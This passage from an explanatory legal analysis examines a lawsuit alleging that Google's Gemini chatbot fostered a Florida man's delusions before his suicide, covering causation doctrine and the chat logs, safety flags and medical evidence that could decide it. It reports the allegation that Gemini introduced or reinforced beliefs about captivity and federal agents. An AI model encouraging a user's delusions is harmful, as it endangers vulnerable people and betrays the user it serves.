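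Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a free decision that breaks the chain between an earlier wrong and the death. There are exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse to die, but not if the person understood the act and could have controlled it. (A court might instead apply the law of Florida, where Gavalas died, and the details vary between states.)

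Under that rule, his state of mind on 2 October is crucial. If he believed he was moving to another place to join his wife, he may not have understood what he was doing. But he also wrote that he was afraid to die and worried about his family. Google could cite those messages as evidence that he understood. He could have held both ideas within an hour, and psychiatrists would probably disagree about which one governed his actions.

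Google could still be liable if Gavalas had a hidden vulnerability, because a defendant is responsible for the full harm they cause even when the victim was unusually easy to harm. If a careless cyclist knocks down a man with haemophilia, the cyclist is responsible for all the bleeding, even though most people would only have bruised. Likewise, if a defect in Gemini harmed Gavalas, Google could not escape liability merely because a less vulnerable man would have dismissed the story.

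The rule applies only once the family has shown that Google did something wrong, and a product is not defective just because one unusual person reacts badly to it. Manufacturers generally have to warn about an allergy only if a substantial number of people have it, although a smaller number may be enough when the reaction is severe. A defendant who worsens an existing illness pays only for the added harm. If Gavalas would soon have become seriously ill anyway, a jury might award less.

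If his medical records showed that he had been briefly paranoid at 30 and had recovered, the complaint's phrase "manufactured delusion" (quoted in Wallman, *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*) would look exaggerated, and jurors might trust the family less. But Gemini could still have made him ill again after six years of being well. No public evidence shows that he already had a fixed delusion and a plan to die before August. Such evidence would damage the case far more than a past episode of paranoia, because the same death might then have happened without Gemini.

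### The evidence that could settle it

The most important evidence would be the full log of Gavalas's conversations with Gemini. Investigators could find the message where each belief first appeared, and check whether Gavalas or Gemini introduced it and whether Gavalas resisted. The family's case would be much stronger if Gemini brought up captivity, federal agents and transference when he was talking about ordinary things, while Google's would be much stronger if he already had similar ideas when the conversations began and pressed Gemini to accept them.

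Google could also replay the log to the version of Gemini he used, with memory switched off or the persona blocked, and compare the replies. This would show whether a particular feature made the replies worse, but not how he would have responded to better ones.

Google's records of the 38 flags would show what triggered each one, when, and whether any employee saw it. They would provide little evidence about whether he was already ill, but they are the best evidence of what Google knew. Internal tests from before the August updates could show whether engineers had seen Gemini encourage delusions and released the features anyway.

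Medical records could show earlier treatment, a family history of psychosis or a prescription for stimulants. A toxicology report could make it more or less likely that drugs made him paranoid, although a negative result would not rule out every drug he might have taken in September. Texts and emails from early 2025 would also help, and phone data might show how he had been sleeping.

A psychiatrist could then combine this material with interviews of his wife, parents, colleagues and friends, a method called a psychological autopsy. Its main weakness is hindsight, because everyone involved knows how he died. Some of the witnesses also have a stake in the lawsuit. As a precaution, another psychiatrist could assess the evidence from before 12 August without being told about Gemini. If that psychiatrist found no sign of illness, a missed prodrome (the early phase of a psychotic illness) would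 be less likely, though some people conceal early symptoms well.

Each side will probably hire its own experts, and the judge can exclude any whose methods are unreliable. Experts on general causation may be more likely to be excluded, because they would rely on case reports, simulations and short experiments. Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert but rarely do. If Google settles, as it did over Character.AI, most of this evidence may never become public.
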